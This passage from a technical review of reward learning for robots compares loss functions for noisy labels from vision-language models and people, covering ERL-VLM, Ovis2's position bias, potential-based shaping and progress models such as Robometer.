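|---|---|---|
| Original rating-based method | cross-entropy | no |
| Balancing only | cross-entropy | yes |
| MAE only | probability MAE | no |
| ERL-VLM | probability MAE | yes |

Luu and colleagues report that both changes helped and that the MAE brought the largest improvement over the original method. Balancing was particularly useful for sweeping and opening the drawer. They present the results only as learning curves, without exact figures for the gains. Each curve averages three runs with ten test episodes per evaluation, so one extra success raises the average by more than three percentage points.

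The rating formula makes a large gain from the MAE somewhat surprising. With three equally wide classes, the probability of any rating stays between 0.22 and 0.43. Suppose Gemini wrongly rates the segment with the highest predicted return as "bad" and correctly rates the lowest as "bad". The gradient with respect to R from the wrong rating is 1.5 times that from the correct one under cross-entropy, and 0.8 times under the MAE. For preferences with a reward difference of 5, the ratios were 148 and 1. Wrong ratings therefore never dominate training the way preferences do when they contradict a confident prediction. The program may include a factor that sharpens the probabilities, which would make the MAE more useful. With only three runs, chance may also explain part of the gain.

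Label smoothing did not help when Luu and colleagues tried it on the drawer task with cross-entropy, spreading a tenth of each label's weight evenly over the three ratings. They suggest that it failed because the share of wrong ratings is hard to estimate. In the example above, smoothing even raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.6.

Luu and colleagues also tried the MAE in RL-VLM-F, an earlier method in which the vision-language model picks the better of two images, but it improved results only slightly. The same change brought much larger gains on some tasks in the RIME experiments, where the wrong labels were random flips. They suspect that ambiguous pairs limited RL-VLM-F more than wrong labels did. If two images show equally poor attempts, either answer carries little information, whichever loss is used.

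Luu and colleagues checked the ratings by having Gemini rate the images from expert trajectories ten times at temperature zero. Where there were three rating levels, they counted only "good" and "bad". The ratings matched the true outcome 90% of the time for sweeping, 65% for the drawer and 67% for the ball. Accuracy varied by only about four percentage points between repetitions, and they conclude that the MAE can handle such minor inconsistencies.

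The small variation does not show whether Gemini's errors are independent or repeat on the same images. If each of 150 images had an independent 35% chance of a wrong rating, the average would also vary by about four points. If Gemini misjudged the same images every time, the average might vary even less, but asking again would not help. Measuring how often the ten ratings of a single image agree would help distinguish these cases.

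Some errors depended on the number of rating levels. With two or four levels, Gemini sometimes gave low ratings to images of an open drawer, which Luu and colleagues attribute to biases in the model. Three levels worked better for the drawer, while two worked best for sweeping. Changing the rating scale may therefore fix errors that a different loss would not.

### Preferences from a smaller model

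Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, found no advantage for the MAE. On four Meta-World tasks, they used Ovis2, an open-weight model with 16 billion parameters, to compare pairs of images. Their learned function is not the reward itself but a potential Φ, which estimates how close a state is to the goal. The agent receives the task's own sparse reward plus

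γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ is zero at the end of an episode, the terms in the discounted sum of extra rewards cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the starting state s₀, so it is the same for every policy. Wrong labels can therefore slow learning but cannot change which policy is optimal.

The learning curves for cross-entropy and the MAE were similar on all four tasks. Müller and Kudenko suggest this might be because Ovis2 tends to prefer whichever image comes second, so its errors are not arbitrary. They measured this tendency by asking Ovis2 about all 10,000 ordered pairs of 100 images for each task.

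| Task | Second image preferred | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 81% | 59.4% |
| Open a window | 94% | 54.7% |
| Open a drawer | 93% | 47.7% |
| Open a door | 89% | 48.5% |

Always choosing the second image would be correct in 49.5% of cases. The labels for the drawer and door tasks, half of the total, were no more accurate than that, so they gave the reward model little to learn from with either loss.

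The method also tolerates bad labels unusually well. On the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced Ovis2 with a simulated teacher of fixed accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, the agent did better overall than with the sparse reward alone, although it tended to start slowly. A tie between two losses in this setting is therefore weak evidence about how they would compare when the agent maximises the reward model's output directly.

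### When a bias becomes noise, and when it becomes signal

Ovis2's bias toward the second image is systematic, but it acts much like random noise because the program draws the two images at random. The counts for the button task imply that about 91% of the labels were correct when the better image came second, and about 29% when it came first. In random order, the average is 60%, as if the program had flipped 40% of the labels.

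The result of Nishimori and colleagues implies that position errors at this average rate are harmless under a symmetric loss such as the MAE. If the error rate were the same for every pair, training with cross-entropy would also produce the right ranking, but the reward difference would converge to only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A shaping potential depends more on the ranking than on the size of the differences, so the two losses could plausibly give similar results even without Müller and Kudenko's explanation.

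The same bias would do much more damage if the program always showed the later of two video frames second. The later frame would be favoured by 91% of the labels when the robot had made progress, and still by 71% when the robot had just dropped the object. A reward model trained with either loss would then learn that dropping the object was an improvement.

A simple safeguard would be to ask about every pair in both orders and keep only the pairs whose two answers agree. If the two answers were independent, about a third of the button pairs would remain, and about 80% of their labels would be correct.

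Averaging and robust losses can reduce the effect of random errors, but they cannot distinguish a bias shared by most of the labels from the true reward, because a loss function can use only the labels the teacher gave for similar behaviour. If nine of ten ratings for opening the wrong drawer are "good", the correct "bad" rating is the outlier, and a robust loss reduces its influence. More ratings from the same teacher only make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

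### Robot progress models

Many of the newest robot reward models predict task progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and their training labels often have a shared bias. A common scheme gives frame t of a successful T-frame demonstration the label t/T, so labeled progress rises at a constant rate. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloth-folding robot whose grasp slips and wrinkles the cloth again while the label keeps rising. Over any H frames the label rises by H/T, so helpful and harmful actions in the same episode receive equal credit.

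Zhao and colleagues correct the labels before training on them. For each frame, their program finds visually similar frames in other episodes, at most one per episode, and averages their labels. Operators pause and detour differently, so the resulting label errors partly cancel. Neighbouring frames from the same episode share a timing error, so averaging them would not remove it.

Each matched label must lie within 0.3 of the original, which limits the effect of a false match much as a Huber threshold limits the effect of an outlier. In 150 real episodes, 98% of frames had a close match elsewhere, and the corrected labels showed progress falling after 13.4% of frames. Zhao and colleagues report a positive trend in the success rate of a real robot trained with the corrected labels. But the method cannot remove an error common to all episodes. If every operator slows down to align the corners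 of the cloth, the averaged label for that stage will still be too high.

Progress models differ in their losses. *Robometer* divides progress into ten bins and uses cross-entropy with two-hot targets. *Event2Reward* (2026) also predicts a distribution over progress values and uses its mean as a shaping potential. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), the model outputs its progress estimate as text, and training maximises the likelihood of that text. *ProcVLM* (2026) predicts a single number and uses the absolute loss. Its labels come largely from other vision-language models, and a second stage of training uses trajectories that people selected for their accurate labels.

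Outliers are a minor problem for these models because every label lies between 0 and 1. If a tenth of the labels for a state are wrong, they can shift the mean by at most 0.1. As with Control Suite rewards, a Huber threshold of 1 would have no effect. The absolute loss could still help if a few demonstrations had unusual timing, since minimizing it gives the median, but a comparison with cross-entropy on the same progress labels is hard to find.

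Adding other kinds of supervision had a large effect in *Robometer*. The table shows two correlations (maximum 1) on robot scenes outside the training data.

| Training data | Predicted progress and elapsed time | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

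The ranking of attempts improved greatly, but the correlation with elapsed time hardly changed. That correlation treats time as the correct measure of progress, so it shares the labels' bias, and a model could score well by tracking time alone. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to benchmarks that contain only successful, steadily advancing demonstrations. They also warn that labels from a foundation model inherit its biases and that occasional human checks may miss systematic errors.

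### Labels from people

There is less evidence on human teachers. Bukharin and colleagues simulated their preference labels because human ones are expensive. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) also uses simulated labels for this reason. It compares an adaptive preference loss with cross-entropy on simulated HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper robots, with labels generated from the true reward.

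Some robot-learning studies collect human labels. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) collected 752 labels for a simulated navigation task from 29 people, mostly experts in computer science and robotics, and another 327 from one person outside these fields. Studies that use such labels to compare losses in continuous control are hard to find, and so are measured human error rates.

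In a simulator, where the true reward determines which of two segments is better, just 327 labels would be enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. If two people labelled the same pairs, comparing their answers would show whether they make the same mistakes. Two people who each err independently on 10% of the pairs would both be wrong on about 1%. If the same clips misled both of them, they could both be wrong on as many as 10%, and in that case the second person's labels would not correct any of the first's errors.
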